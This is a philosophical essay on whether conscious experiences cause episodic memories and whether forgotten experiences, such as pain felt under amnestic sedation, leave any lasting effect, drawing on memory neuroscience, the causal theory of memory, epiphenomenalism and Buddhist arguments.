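# Episodic memory as the causal trace of conscious experience, and whether unremembered experiences have effects

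## Experience states, episodic memory and ways of being unremembered

Episodic memory is memory of particular events from one's own past, such as a first day at school or last night's dinner. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how it is connected to conscious experience, including whether an experience helps cause the later memory of it and whether an experience that leaves no memory has any effects.

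Both questions come up in ordinary hospital work. A woman arrives at an emergency department with a dislocated shoulder. A doctor gives her a sedative that also interferes with new memories, then pulls the joint back into place. She groans during the pull. When a nurse asks, she gives her name and says that it hurts. Ten minutes after waking, she recalls none of this. If she was in pain, did the pain have any effect on her that continued after it ended? If not, is that a reason to think that there was no pain, or that it did not matter? If she had remembered the pain, would the pain itself have helped to cause the memory?

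The woman is invented, but her situation is common. Andreassen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) followed 103 patients at a Danish hospital who received remimazolam, a very short-acting sedative, mostly for resetting joints and fractures (*Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department*). Staff saw signs of pain (waking, moaning, a grimace) in 41% of them. Ten minutes after the patients woke, all but two said they remembered no pain. The same staff gave the drug and collected the answers, and some patients had also had opioids, so we can't tell from these figures how much anyone felt. The Royal College of Anaesthetists counts blunting the recall of pain among the important aims of sedation, so loss of recall is not just a side effect.

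### Experience states and kinds of memory

An experience state is whatever state of a system is, or carries, what the subject is experiencing at a given moment. In the patient, it is whatever brain activity during the pull makes the difference between her hurting and not hurting. The definition includes both "is" and "carries" because some philosophers hold that the pain is that brain activity, while others hold that the activity produces or underlies the pain, which is something further.

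The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced episodic memory in 1972 as a contrast to semantic memory, which is memory for facts and concepts. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, illustrates the contrast with someone who learns, over coffee in a Caracas café, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela. The memory of sitting in the café is episodic and the knowledge about the capital is semantic. Tulving first distinguished the two systems by how they work. He held that episodic memory organises its contents by time and place, while semantic memory organises them by meaning, and he thought episodic memories were more likely to change when retrieved and more easily forgotten. In 1985 he added autonoetic consciousness, the awareness of an event as part of one's own past, which he took to be necessary for episodic memory. De Brigard argues that it is not necessary, partly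 because Tulving defined it inconsistently over the years and partly because some documented patients seem to have episodic memories without this awareness. The causal questions about the sedated patient need only the older notion, because they depend on whether she can retrieve information about that particular event, whatever the retrieval feels like.

Some researchers doubt that episodic memory is a separate system. Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll (2024), in *Eliminating episodic memory?*, trace the doubt to a patient called K.C., who after a head injury could not recollect anything that had happened to him or imagine his future. Brain imaging later showed that remembering and imagining use much the same network, and many theorists now propose that a single system builds scenes for both. Andonovski and his co-authors think the evidence still favours some specialised memory processes.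 Even if they are wrong, people do recall events, and we can still ask what that recall depends on.

Rugg and Renoult, in *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*, include a causal connection in their definition of memory. A mental representation counts as a memory of an event only if it would not exist had the person not experienced the event. By this definition, a vivid picture of something that never happened is imagination, even if it feels like remembering. The event need not be the only source of the memory's content, since people also fill in memories with general knowledge and expectation. The definition leaves open whether the felt experience causes the memory or only the accompanying brain activity does.

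Non-episodic learning is lasting change without recall of the event that produced it. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, lists several kinds and the brain regions they rely on: habits in the basal ganglia, learned responses to threat in the amygdala, and eyeblink conditioning in the cerebellum, where a person learns to blink at a tone that has regularly preceded a puff of air. Non-episodic learning also includes priming (a recent encounter makes something easier to recognise), changes in sensitivity to pain, and facts that a person still knows after forgetting how they learned them. The visitor to Caracas may forget the café completely but still know that Caracas is the capital, in which case the forgotten afternoon has had a lasting effect. The sedated patient might likewise stiffen the next time somebody takes hold of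 her arm, without knowing why.

### From event to memory

The patient uses working memory to keep the nurse's question in mind long enough to answer it. Working memory holds information briefly for the task at hand, before anything reaches long-term storage. A lasting memory requires further processing, which researchers usually divide into encoding, consolidation and retrieval.

Encoding is the initial registration of the event. Cells that happen to be more excitable at the time are more likely than their neighbours to become part of the record (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, *Engram neurons*, 2023). That record is fragile at first. During consolidation, which begins within hours, the cells make new proteins and strengthen the connections among those that were active together. Drugs that block protein synthesis soon after learning prevent consolidation. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus,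 a structure deep in the temporal lobe, replays the recent pattern of activity, sometimes at twenty or more times its original speed. Over weeks or longer, this replay helps the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, support a version of the memory by itself, often with only the gist left.

In this account, the hippocampus works rather like an index. Rugg and Renoult describe its stored patterns as representations of representations, because they specify which pattern of activity in the neocortex went with an event rather than containing its sights and sounds. Retrieval happens when a cue that partly matches the original activity sets off the whole hippocampal pattern, which then partly reinstates the activity in the neocortex. They point out that the brain therefore keeps a record of how it processed an event, not a neutral copy. A memory of the shoulder being reset would derive from how the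 patient's brain processed it at the time.

Encoding and consolidation leave behind a lasting change called a trace, which neuroscientists also call an engram. More generally, a trace is any lasting change in a system that depends on an earlier state of that system, so conditioned responses leave traces too. Storage is a narrower term that means writing an experience into episodic memory in a form that allows later retrieval.

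Much of the evidence that engram cells play a causal role in memory comes from interventions, in which experimenters set one variable to a chosen value, leave the rest of the mechanism alone, and see what changes downstream. Guskjolen and Cembrowski report that when experimenters silence the cells that were active while an animal learned something, the animal fails to retrieve that memory but can still learn new things. When they activate those cells artificially, the animal shows partial retrieval even without the usual cues. Most of these animals were rodents, typically trained to associate a place with a shock, so applying the result to a person's memory of an afternoon in hospital is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

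### Never stored, lost, or out of reach

An unremembered experience is one that the subject cannot later recall. This can happen in three ways. The brain may never have stored the experience, because encoding or consolidation failed. It may have stored the experience and then lost it, as new connections overwrote the trace or old ones decayed. Or the trace may still exist, but the person cannot retrieve it. Retrieval depends on how well present cues and bodily state match those at encoding, so a person may recall in one setting what they could not recall in another.

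These look alike from the outside. Xu, Prat and colleagues (2025), in *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, note that researchers infer forgetting only from a failed attempt to retrieve, and still disagree about whether ordinary forgetting is mostly loss of the trace or mostly loss of access. To study this, they had 33 students learn Swahili words with their English translations and fitted a model of memory to each student's answers and response times. In the model, every encounter with a word pair leaves a trace that decays as a power of the time since. The strength of the memory, *A*, is the logarithm of the sum of these traces, and the probability of retrieving it is 1/(1 + e^(−*A*)). At *A* = 0 the student has an even chance of producing the word. The probability falls as the traces decay but never reaches zero, so the model has no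 point at which the memory is gone.

Brain scans taken at rest months earlier predicted how fast each student forgot, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured speeds. The most predictive connections ran within the default mode network, a set of regions active at rest that includes the hippocampus, and between that network and sensory areas. If the students had differed mainly in retrieval, Xu and colleagues would have expected connections with the frontal and parietal regions that control deliberate recall to matter most. They conclude that lost traces are the better explanation. The evidence is modest, because it is a correlation in a small group who learned vocabulary for twelve minutes, and Rugg and Renoult cite animal work in which forgetting was reversible. Forgetting probably occurs both when traces are lost and when retrieval fails.

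The argument that an unremembered experience changes nothing applies only to experiences that the brain never stored. If a trace formed and later decayed, the experience made a difference while the trace lasted, and the brain may have used the trace during that time. If the trace survives but cannot be retrieved, the experience still makes a difference. Even a failure to store an experience does not show that it changed nothing, because it can have effects at the time and leave non-episodic traces. A patient given a sedative that blocks memory formation is closest to the never-stored case, but ten minutes of questioning cannot prove that her brain never stored the experience.

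### Experience, role and cause

Philosophers use "conscious" in at least two senses, which are easy to confuse in a case like this patient's. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself or what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness, which concerns what the rest of the mind can do with the state's content. In Block's definition, as quoted in Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Content can be poised without any process ever using it. A state is interpreted only when another process takes it as input and then behaves in a way that depends on its content. When the patient answers that it hurts, her speech system has apparently interpreted the state. Her answer is only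 evidence about whether she was also phenomenally conscious at that moment.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplified example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. The patient fits this definition rather well. It doesn't include later recall, so under it her amnesia has no bearing on whether she was in pain. A state with no effects is a harder case for a functionalist, and the answer depends largely on how "tends" is read. A single occurrence with no effects might still be pain if it only has to be of a kind that normally has them, but not if each occurrence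 has to play the causal role itself.

In the usual version of epiphenomenalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) sets out, brain events cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects. Thomas Huxley compared mental events in 1874 to a locomotive's steam whistle, which doesn't help the engine run. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* has a stronger version, in which mental events cause nothing at all, not even other mental events. On either version, when a patient groans in pain, one brain event causes both the pain and the groan, and the pain does not cause the groan. Epiphenomenalism covers every experience, including those people remember in detail for decades. An experience state that happens not to be stored or used, by contrast, has no effects because of its position in a particular brain at a particular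 time. Finding such a state would not show that remembered pains also have no effects.

### Four claims about a forgotten pain

When people say that a forgotten pain was nothing, they may mean that it had no effect, that nobody can detect its effects, that it was never an experience, or that it does not matter. It is easy to confuse these claims. In *Iatrogenic Torture*, the philosopher Marks recounts asking his doctor about sedation for a minor operation. The doctor conceded that sedated patients sometimes cry out, but told him, "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen." Taken literally, this means that there was no experience. But the doctor was also reassuring Marks that such an experience would not matter, and his only support for either claim was the absence of a memory.

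The claim that a pain had no effect is about computational effects, meaning differences in later processing or behaviour that depend on the content of the pain state. Heat from firing neurons does not count. A single counterexample refutes the claim, and the patient's "yes" is one if the pain state helped to produce it. Someone who wants to say that her pain had no effect will normally have to settle for the weaker claim that it had no lasting effect.

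Whether an effect is detected depends on the tests as well as on the patient, so a patient can show no effect on any test they are given and still carry a trace. The Danish staff asked patients about memory and pain ten minutes after they woke. They did not check whether patients flinched more readily the following week, and a question about recall would not have detected that.

The claim that there was no experience is about the moment of the procedure, so later events can only be evidence for or against it, unless one adds a theory on which they help determine what was conscious. In some cases there are real grounds for doubting that there was an experience. LeDoux argues that the circuits behind reflex-like responses to danger run in parallel with those that construct the feeling of fear, and that reflexes to injury do not prove conscious pain. A groan alone may therefore be weak evidence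 of experience. An appropriate answer to a question is better evidence, though still not proof. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined an "amnestic" drug that would remove even this evidence. As Rapaport (2011) summarises it, the drug lets the patient feel the pain, paralyses her so that she shows no sign of it, and leaves her with no memory of it. The description makes sense, which suggests that having a pain, showing it and remembering it are at least different concepts, whether or not each can fully occur without the others in a real brain.

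The claim that a forgotten pain does not matter is a value judgement, and facts about memory traces cannot establish it on their own. The blog Conscious Entities (2013) presents an argument that tries to derive the claim from such facts, as an objection to the blog's own view. It maintains that if I have forgotten the pain, my mind is in exactly the state it would have been in without it, and it makes no sense to worry about a difference that does not exist. The first step does not follow from forgetting alone, since a person can forget an event and still be changed by it. The second step assumes that a pain is worth worrying about only because of the difference it makes later. Some clinicians appear to share this assumption. A newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2000), complained that since the introduction of midazolam, a sedative that causes amnesia, concern for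 patients' actual comfort had been giving way to the axiom that "if the patient doesn't remember the pain, no harm has been done him."

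## How a stored experience causes a memory, and an unread one changes nothing

If the sedated patient had remembered the pull on her shoulder, most people would say she remembered it because it hurt and her brain kept a record of it. If her brain kept no record, and nothing else in her used the pain, it is hard to see how the pain could have changed anything afterwards. Both thoughts come from one argument about what depends on what, reconstructed below from ideas that many philosophers and memory researchers share.

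### The argument in steps

For experiences that the brain stores, the argument goes like this:

1. An experience is a state that the brain computes. Call this state *E*.
2. When the brain stores an experience, it copies some of the content of *E* into episodic memory.
3. If that content had been different, while everything else that feeds into the record stayed the same, the memory would have been different.
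4. If a later state depends on an earlier one in this way, the earlier state is one of its causes.
5. So a stored experience is one of the causes of the memory of it.

For experiences that the brain neither stores nor uses, it continues:

6. The content of *E* can make a difference to later processing or behaviour only if the brain stores it or another process interprets it.
7. In some cases the brain does not store *E* and no other process interprets it.
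8. In those cases, the content of *E* makes no difference to later processing or behaviour.

Most of the philosophical dispute is over premise 1. McDermott defends something close to it in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*. When a signal arrives from a hurt toe, it includes the pain's location. On McDermott's view, the experience is an aspect of how the brain processes such messages, and no further process does the feeling. Anyone who thinks felt pain is something extra that brain activity produces can reply that the activity causes both the pain and the memory, and premise 1 assumes that this is wrong.

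Premise 2 includes the words "some of the content" because records are coarse. Suppose the patient's pain built up over four seconds, and her brain recorded only that it hurt badly. A pain that built up over five seconds would have left the same record. Her memory then depends on how bad the pain was but not on its exact timing, so an experience can be a cause of a memory even if most of its detail has no effect on that memory. The condition in premise 3 matters because the doctor may have warned her that the pull would hurt a lot. If she would have formed the same record from the warning alone, the pain did not cause that part of her memory, even though the memory is accurate.

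Premise 6 is nearly true by definition, because any process whose behaviour depends on the state's content counts as interpreting it. Step 8 therefore follows easily, but we need evidence for premise 7, that an experience is ever in this position.

### Three switches

A small model makes it easier to see how much premise 7 asks for. Let *E* be the strength of the patient's pain, from 0 to 3. The pain can reach three places: immediate use (*U*), such as her answer to the nurse; the episodic record (*R*); and non-episodic learning (*N*), such as a readiness to stiffen when somebody takes hold of her arm. A switch stands in front of each, with the value 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off:

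*U* = *u* × *E*,  *R* = *r* × *E*,  *N* = *n* × *E*

We can now intervene by changing *E* from 0 to 3, leaving the switches and the shoulder alone, and seeing which of the three outcomes changes. We have to intervene on *E* itself because pulling harder on the shoulder would also set off reflexes that bypass the pain, and those would change regardless of the switches.

| Immediate use | Episodic record | Non-episodic learning | What changes when *E* changes | What it would look like in the patient |
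|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | *U*, *R* and *N* | She says it hurts, remembers it, and stiffens next time |
| on | on | off | *U* and *R* | She says it hurts and remembers it |
| on | off | on | *U* and *N* | She says it hurts, forgets, and stiffens next time |
| on | off | off | *U* | She says it hurts and forgets |
| off | on | on | *R* and *N* | No sign at the time, but she remembers it and stiffens next time |
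| off | on | off | *R* | No sign at the time, but she remembers it |
| off | off | on | *N* | No sign at the time and no memory, but she stiffens next time |
| off | off | off | nothing | No sign at the time or later |

The record is off in four of the eight settings, but the pain still changes something in three of those four. The bottom row is the only setting where the pain has no effect. So we can't conclude that a pain had no effect just because the brain did not store it.

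The patient told the nurse that it hurt. If the patient's answer depended on the pain, immediate use was on, and she belongs in one of the two rows where she says it hurts and then forgets. Which one depends on whether she reacts differently the next time. But a drowsy patient might have said yes to anything, which the nurse could check by asking whether her other shoulder hurts. If she says yes again, her answer is poor evidence that anything was reading the pain, and she might be in either of the rows where immediate use and the record are both off.

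Another patient, H.M., could form no new episodic memories after surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Faw's *Neurotypical subjective experience is caused by a hippocampal simulation* ties ordinary experience to the making of new episodic memories. A commenter, Eric Thomson, objected that H.M. could still talk well enough and that nobody seemed to think he had lost consciousness. If Thomson is right, H.M. spent decades having conscious experiences that he could use immediately but not store as episodic memories.

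Three switches are also far too few. Reducing Suffering's *Consciousness Is a Process, Not a Moment* describes how a person who steps on a tack feels for it, looks at the foot, and resolves never to use tacks again. Meanwhile, stress hormones enter the blood, the brain forms a picture of the body's altered state, and dozens of other responses start. The injury may cause some of these responses directly, without the experience. Any that do take the experience as input count as readers of it, and the pain would belong in the bottom row only if all of them failed.

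The equations leave out two more things. The first is that effects can spread. If the patient says "it hurts", she may hear herself say so and remember having said it. The nurse may write it down. Her medical notes can then record her pain even if she doesn't remember it, and that record may change the dose the next doctor gives her.

The other omission is time. What the patient feels during the second half of the pull depends partly on her brain's state during the first half, so the earlier part of a lasting pain affects the later part. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Tractatus de Conscientia*, a sketch of a theory of consciousness in numbered theses, treat this kind of persistence as essential. They measure it by the mutual information between the experience at one moment and the experience a short time later, which is how much you can learn about one from the other. They hold that if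 the value is zero, the present cannot bind to its immediate future and the episode breaks into fragments. So for the bottom row to describe an experience at all, *E* should stand for the whole episode. The row then means that nothing after the episode depends on it.

### A variable that nothing reads

Programmers deal with the bottom row all the time. Take this short program:

```
pressure = read_sensor()
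pain = 3 * pressure
print("procedure finished")
```

The second line computes a value for `pain`, and no later line reads it. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine, may delete the second line because the output is the same without it. If a later line printed `pain`, saved it to a file, or used it to adjust the sensor's threshold for next time, the compiler would have to keep the second line. These three uses correspond to the three switches.

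Suppose the program had an extra line that prints `pain` only if somebody presses a key. The compiler must keep the calculation because somebody might press it. But if nobody does during a run, changing the value of `pain` doesn't change the output. An unread experience in a human brain would nearly always be like this. The patient's pain could have affected what she said if the nurse had asked, but the nurse was busy. Saying that this occurrence of pain changed nothing doesn't imply that the brain could do without the machinery for pain, just as an alarm is still worth having if it doesn't ring on a given night.

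The compiler parallel supports the claim that an unread state makes no later difference, but it doesn't show whether that state was an experience. A compiler checks only that the output stays the same. If the second line of some much larger program did amount to an experience, deleting it would remove the experience without changing the output. Some theories do imply an answer. Closer To Truth's *Bach's Cortical Conductor Theory* summarises Joscha Bach's view that consciousness is a memory of what the brain last attended to. If he is right, a state that left no memory even for a moment was never conscious.

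### What "no computational trace" rules out

Even a variable that a program never reads has physical effects, since deleting the line that sets it would save a little time and electricity. Every brain state has physical effects too, because neurons that fire use glucose, move ions across their membranes and give off heat, whether or not any other process takes their activity as input.

Step 8 covers only computational effects, which must depend on the state's content. If severe pain warms a patch of cortex slightly more than mild pain does, the warmth carries some information about the pain, and a good enough thermometer could recover it. If nothing in the brain responds to the difference, the warmth is only a physical by-product. But if the extra warmth makes nearby neurons fire more readily, the pain has affected later processing by a route that the model left out. The effect is computational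 if something in the system responds differently to different contents, whether or not the brain evolved to use that route.

Work by Anastassiou, Perin, Markram and Koch, discussed in Conscious Entities, suggests that the weak electric fields around neurons can influence neighbouring neurons. Researchers had generally assumed that neurons affect one another only at synapses, the junctions between them, and that the fields were too small to matter except in unusual conditions. Anyone who wants to show that a particular state had no computational effects would therefore have to check more than the synapses. But the finding does not show that every experience leaves a computational trace, because a field that affected neighbouring neurons in the same way whatever the content of the experience would carry no information about that content.

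Sienicki and Sienicki define conscious availability in a way that fits this kind of test. Their "record channel" is any output that varies systematically with a system's internal state, such as speech, writing, a button press or an eye movement. Content *X* is "consciously available" if setting *X* to a different value, while the instructions, timing and stimulus stay the same, changes the probabilities of what appears in the channel a time Δ later. Testing this means intervening on *E* and observing the outcome in behaviour. However, the channel differs from episodic memory because it includes a groan that depends on the pain but excludes a memory that the patient never mentions or acts on.

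Under this definition, whether an experience has an effect always depends on the test and the delay. A change in the patient's pain changes her answer if Δ is five seconds and the nurse asks whether it hurts, but not if Δ is ten minutes and the nurse asks what she remembers. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish being able to report a content and use it to guide action from a weaker relation they call trace access, in which the content leaves measurable marks that the system does not use. The imaginary warm patch of cortex would be an example of trace access.

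They are less clear about whether a state in the bottom row could be an experience. They describe an integrated state that cannot reach action or report as a "functionally mute" episode, which suggests that it could. But one of their axioms requires the contents of a conscious episode to be able to influence future action or report, which suggests otherwise. The words "able to" may partly reconcile the two claims, since a state may be able to influence action but never have the opportunity.

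### When a memory comes from an experience

People more often reason in the opposite direction, from a memory to an experience. They remember the dentist's drill and conclude that they once felt it. The causal theory of memory explains when this inference is right. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the theory in 1966, and *Is Episodic Memory a Preservative Cognitive System?* (Casey, 2024) calls it the dominant account in contemporary philosophy of memory. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* sets out the three conditions they began with. A person remembers an event only if they now represent it with reasonable accuracy, they observed it at the time, and their past experience of it helped to produce a state or series of states in them that finally helped to produce the present representation.

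The causal condition rules out lucky guesses. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, imagine Roger, who sees a magic show, loses all memory of his past in an accident, and starts making up stories about his past. One of the stories happens to match the show perfectly. Although Roger saw the show and his story is accurate, he isn't remembering it, because his experience of the show played no part in causing the story.

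A causal link to an experience isn't enough for remembering it, though. In Martin and Deutscher's example, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray tells him the whole story, and later Kent forgets that he heard it from Gray and thinks he remembers the accident. His experience of the accident caused his present picture of it, by way of Gray. The sedated patient would be in Kent's position if she read in her notes that she had groaned and said it hurt, and then came to picture the scene. Her pain would be one of the causes of the picture, since it led to her answer, the nurse's note and her reading. Premise 4 would be satisfied, but she wouldn't be remembering the pain. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the causal path to run through a state inside the person that the experience produced and that helps produce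 the later recall. Most philosophers now call this state a memory trace.

That condition still admits cases that aren't remembering. Suppose somebody hypnotises Roger at the magic show and leaves him highly suggestible. Later, while he is still in that state, his friend Lane describes the show and Roger accepts every word. The experience left a lasting change in Roger that helps to explain his picture of the show, but the content came from Lane. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher held that the trace must itself carry the content, as the grooves of a record do, and they called it a "structural analogue" of the experience. Later writers have mostly dropped that phrase because they think philosophers shouldn't decide in advance what form the brain's records take. Premise 2 can drop it too, since the trace has to depend on the content of the experience but need not resemble it.

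A person can also remember without knowing it. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who believes he invented a scene that he actually saw as a child. They count this as remembering because the right causal path exists. On their account, whether someone is remembering does not depend on whether they feel that they are.

### Shared traces and remembering as imagining

Many memory researchers now doubt that each event leaves its own trace, which would be the simplest case for the causal theory. In the philosopher John Sutton's influential account, each experience slightly adjusts the strengths of connections in a network, and later experiences adjust many of the same connections. Langland-Hassan calls a trace "monogamous" if it supports memory of exactly one event and "promiscuous" if several events shaped it and it helps us remember all of them.

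Suppose our patient has dislocated the same shoulder three times, and felt pains *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃. What she now recalls might be something like

*M* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + *w*₃*E*₃ + *K*

where the *w*'s say how much each occasion contributes and *K* is whatever she fills in from general knowledge. If none of the *w*'s is zero, changing any of the three pains would change the memory, so all three are among its causes. The formula does not say which of the three occasions she is remembering. That is a serious problem for Martin and Deutscher, who wanted the trace to settle it. It is much less of a problem for premise 5, which says only that the experience is one of the memory's causes. It does mean that the influence of any single experience may be small.

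Retelling also makes the path longer. Rugg and Renoult note that the brain probably re-encodes old memories when people recall them. A forty-year-old memory may therefore be linked to the event only through a chain of earlier recollections, and an error in one can carry over to later ones.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian goes further and denies that remembering requires any causal connection to the event. On his simulation theory, to remember is to imagine the past. As Michaelian and Robins explain his reasoning, a retrieved memory usually mixes content from the event with content from elsewhere, and the share that comes from the event ranges from most of it to none. The same mental process seems to be at work throughout, so Michaelian sees no reason to think that the cases with none are different in kind. He also appeals to the overlap in the brain between remembering and imagining the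 future, since people can imagine future events without having experienced them. On his view, a person remembers when a reliable system of this sort produces an accurate representation of an event from their past. According to Langland-Hassan, Michaelian at first struggled to exclude relearning from this definition and now thinks that philosophers shouldn't try to.

If Michaelian is right, premise 2 is false of some memories, because the brain forms them without using anything stored from the event. But simulation theorists agree that imagination draws on stored content from past experiences, and much ordinary recall will draw on content from the very event being recalled. In rod
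ent experiments, silencing the cells active during learning blocked later retrieval, which shows that at least some memories depend on stored content in this way. This doesn't refute the simulation theory, which requires only that remembering without such dependence be possible. The dispute is largely about which mental states should count as memories. The argument about causes can hold either way, provided that it doesn't claim that every memory of an event comes from an experience of it.

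Perrin's proposal, which Michaelian and Robins also describe, weakens premise 2 in a different way. Perrin suggests that no content passes from the experience to the memory. Having once built a perception of a scene makes it easier to build that scene again, much as a pianist finds a piece easier the second time. The experience would still be a cause of the memory, but through practice instead of copying.

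### False and implanted memories

False memories show how inferring a particular experience from a memory can go wrong. In a standard experiment described in Silins's *Speak, Memory*, people study a list that includes "butter", "food", "eat", "sandwich" and "rye". Many of them later seem to remember "bread", which was not on the list. Some versions ask which of two speakers said the word, so that the question is about the event and not just about vocabulary. Elizabeth Loftus's studies of car accidents showed that people's apparent memories of an event can also change afterwards.

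These memories are false, but experiences are among their causes. A person remembers "bread" partly because they heard words such as "butter" and "sandwich", and would not have remembered it if they had studied a list about chairs and tables instead. Hearing "bread" can't have caused the memory, because the person never heard it. A vivid memory is therefore good evidence that something in the past produced it, but weaker evidence that the event it represents did.

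If a surgeon could set the patient's record directly to *R* = 3 while she slept and nobody touched her shoulder, she would wake up recalling severe pain that she never felt. In the model, changing *E* changes *R* when the record switch is on, but changing *R* afterwards does not change *E*. The possibility of implanting a memory therefore does not undermine premise 5. It shows only that something other than an experience could produce such a record. Silins draws a stronger lesson from the word lists, that the brain builds accurate and inaccurate memories in the same way, from whatever is available at the time of recall. That may well be right about the process, but what is available usually includes traces of earlier experiences, as Silins allows.

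### Does remembering show that we noticed our experiences?

A much older argument also starts from memory and tries to establish something about all experience. The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga gave it in the sixth century, and Uriah Kriegel and Anna Giustina have revived it. In simple form it runs:

- A person can remember an event only if they were aware of it when it happened.
- Every conscious state is one that its subject could later remember.
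- So people are aware of every conscious state while they are in it.

Kriegel, in *Dignāga's Argument for the Awareness Principle*, calls the conclusion the awareness principle. It would mean that someone in pain is always aware of the pain as well as of the shoulder. If that awareness were a separate process that took the pain as its input, every conscious pain would have at least one reader, no experience could go completely uninterpreted, and the bottom row of the table would be empty. Dignāga himself thought that an experience is aware of itself without a second process, so on his version the bottom row could still contain experiences.

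Silins thinks the argument fails. The first premise concerns what people do remember, while the second concerns what they could remember, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Kriegel and Giustina fix this by strengthening the first premise to cover possible memories, so that if it is possible for someone to remember a state, they were aware of it. Silins responds with a counterexample. Eric's friend arranges a singing telegram outside his building, but Eric rushes past with his earbuds in and never hears it. It was possible for him to hear and remember the song, but he was not aware of it. Nobody can both remember hearing the song and never have been aware of hearing it, but that claim is weaker than the strengthened premise and doesn't establish the conclusion.

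One can restrict the premise to states that a person was actually in, which excludes the case of Eric, who had no experience of the song. Silins replies that this version lacks support. Actual memories may require actual awareness, but it is unclear why merely possible memories should require it too.

The claim that every conscious state could be remembered is also doubtful. George Sperling flashed twelve letters at people for up to half a second, then played a tone just after the letters had gone to indicate one row. People could report three or four letters from whichever row the tone picked out, but not the letters in the other rows. They also said they had seen all twelve. If they did consciously see all of them as particular letters, they had experiences they could not later remember. If instead the brain processed the letters unconsciously until the tone sounded, people recalled letters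 they had not been conscious of, which casts doubt on the premise that memory requires earlier conscious awareness. Some defenders of the argument may not mean conscious awareness, but Silins thinks their premise is still doubtful, because a brain can process letters unconsciously without the person being aware of them in any sense.

A more modest defender might say that the experiences we remember all came with awareness, and that it would be odd if the forgotten ones were different. Silins compares this to concluding that all emeralds are observed because all observed emeralds are. If an experience needs awareness to get into memory, we would remember only experiences that came with it, even if others came without it.

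Chaturvedi, in *Recall the Memory Argument for Inner Awareness*, challenges a different assumption, that people remember their experiences as well as the things they experienced. He argues that someone who recalls a car accident may remember only how the world appeared, such as how the car looked and how the bang sounded, and not the experience itself. If so, the memory gives no reason to believe that the person was separately aware of the experience at the time. The experience could still have helped cause the memory, since a state can be a cause without being what the memory is about.

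### The rat bite

Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist philosopher, had already offered a counterexample to Dignāga. His opponent asks how the mind could remember its own past states if it was not aware of them. Shantideva replies, in the translations collected in the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.23*, that memory comes from a connection with something else that was experienced, as with a rat's poison. The reply is so brief that commentators have explained it in several ways. Kapstein (2016), in *QUERY*, reports Prajñākaramati's explanation, in which rat venom enters a person's body and the person does not recall the incident until a thunderstorm brings the memory out. The venom lies dormant until the thunder acts on it, and Kapstein stresses that it is not supposed to cause forgetting. If the person really remembers the incident, memory doesn't require an earlier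 act of self-awareness.

In another version, which Silins takes from the philosopher Jay Garfield, a rat bites a hibernating bear without the bear noticing. In spring the bear wakes with an infected wound and knows from the pain that something bit it. Silins doubts that this is episodic memory, and he seems right, because the bear has inferred the bite. The case would also fail Martin and Deutscher's requirement that a person have experienced what they remember.

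Kalyāṇadeva, a commentator whom Tsadra Foundation also includes, tells a version of the story in which the memory is mistaken. In summer, when people believe that rats are poisonous, a snake bites a man who doesn't see it. He notices the harm to his body and seems to recall that a rat poisoned him. His wound is a real trace of the bite, but it has led him to remember the wrong animal.

The wound and the venom are traces of events, but they need not be traces of experiences. This difference matters for the sedated patient, who wakes with a sore shoulder and may conclude that resetting it must have hurt. Her conclusion could be true, and the procedure certainly helped to cause it. But she inferred it from the soreness, and would have done so even if she had felt nothing during the pull, so changing *E* alone would not have changed her conclusion.

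## Whether the experience or its physical basis causes the memory

Suppose that this time the sedated patient does remember the pull on her shoulder. While the doctor pulled, her brain was in a state *P*, she felt pain *Q*, and her brain formed a record *R*. Premise 1 of the argument treats *P* and *Q* as one thing, the experience state *E*. Anyone who thinks they are two things has to say which of them produced *R*. Epiphenomenalists say that *P* did and that the pain had no part in it, just as a bite can leave a wound without being felt.

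### A chain and a fork

Interactionists think that experiences are not physical but do affect the brain. They would draw a chain:

*P* → *Q* → *R*

Epiphenomenalists draw a fork:

*Q* ← *P* → *R*

In the fork, one brain process causes both the pain and the record, but the pain doesn't cause the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a barometer, which regularly falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. It may even be true that there would have been no storm if the barometer hadn't fallen. In the same way, "she wouldn't remember it if it hadn't hurt" can be true in the fork, even though the pain doesn't cause the memory.

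Premise 3 of the argument avoids this kind of mistake by holding fixed everything else that affects the record. In the fork, that includes *P*, and if *P* stays the same, changing *Q* makes no difference to *R*. An epiphenomenalist can therefore accept premise 3 for the brain state and reject it for the felt pain.

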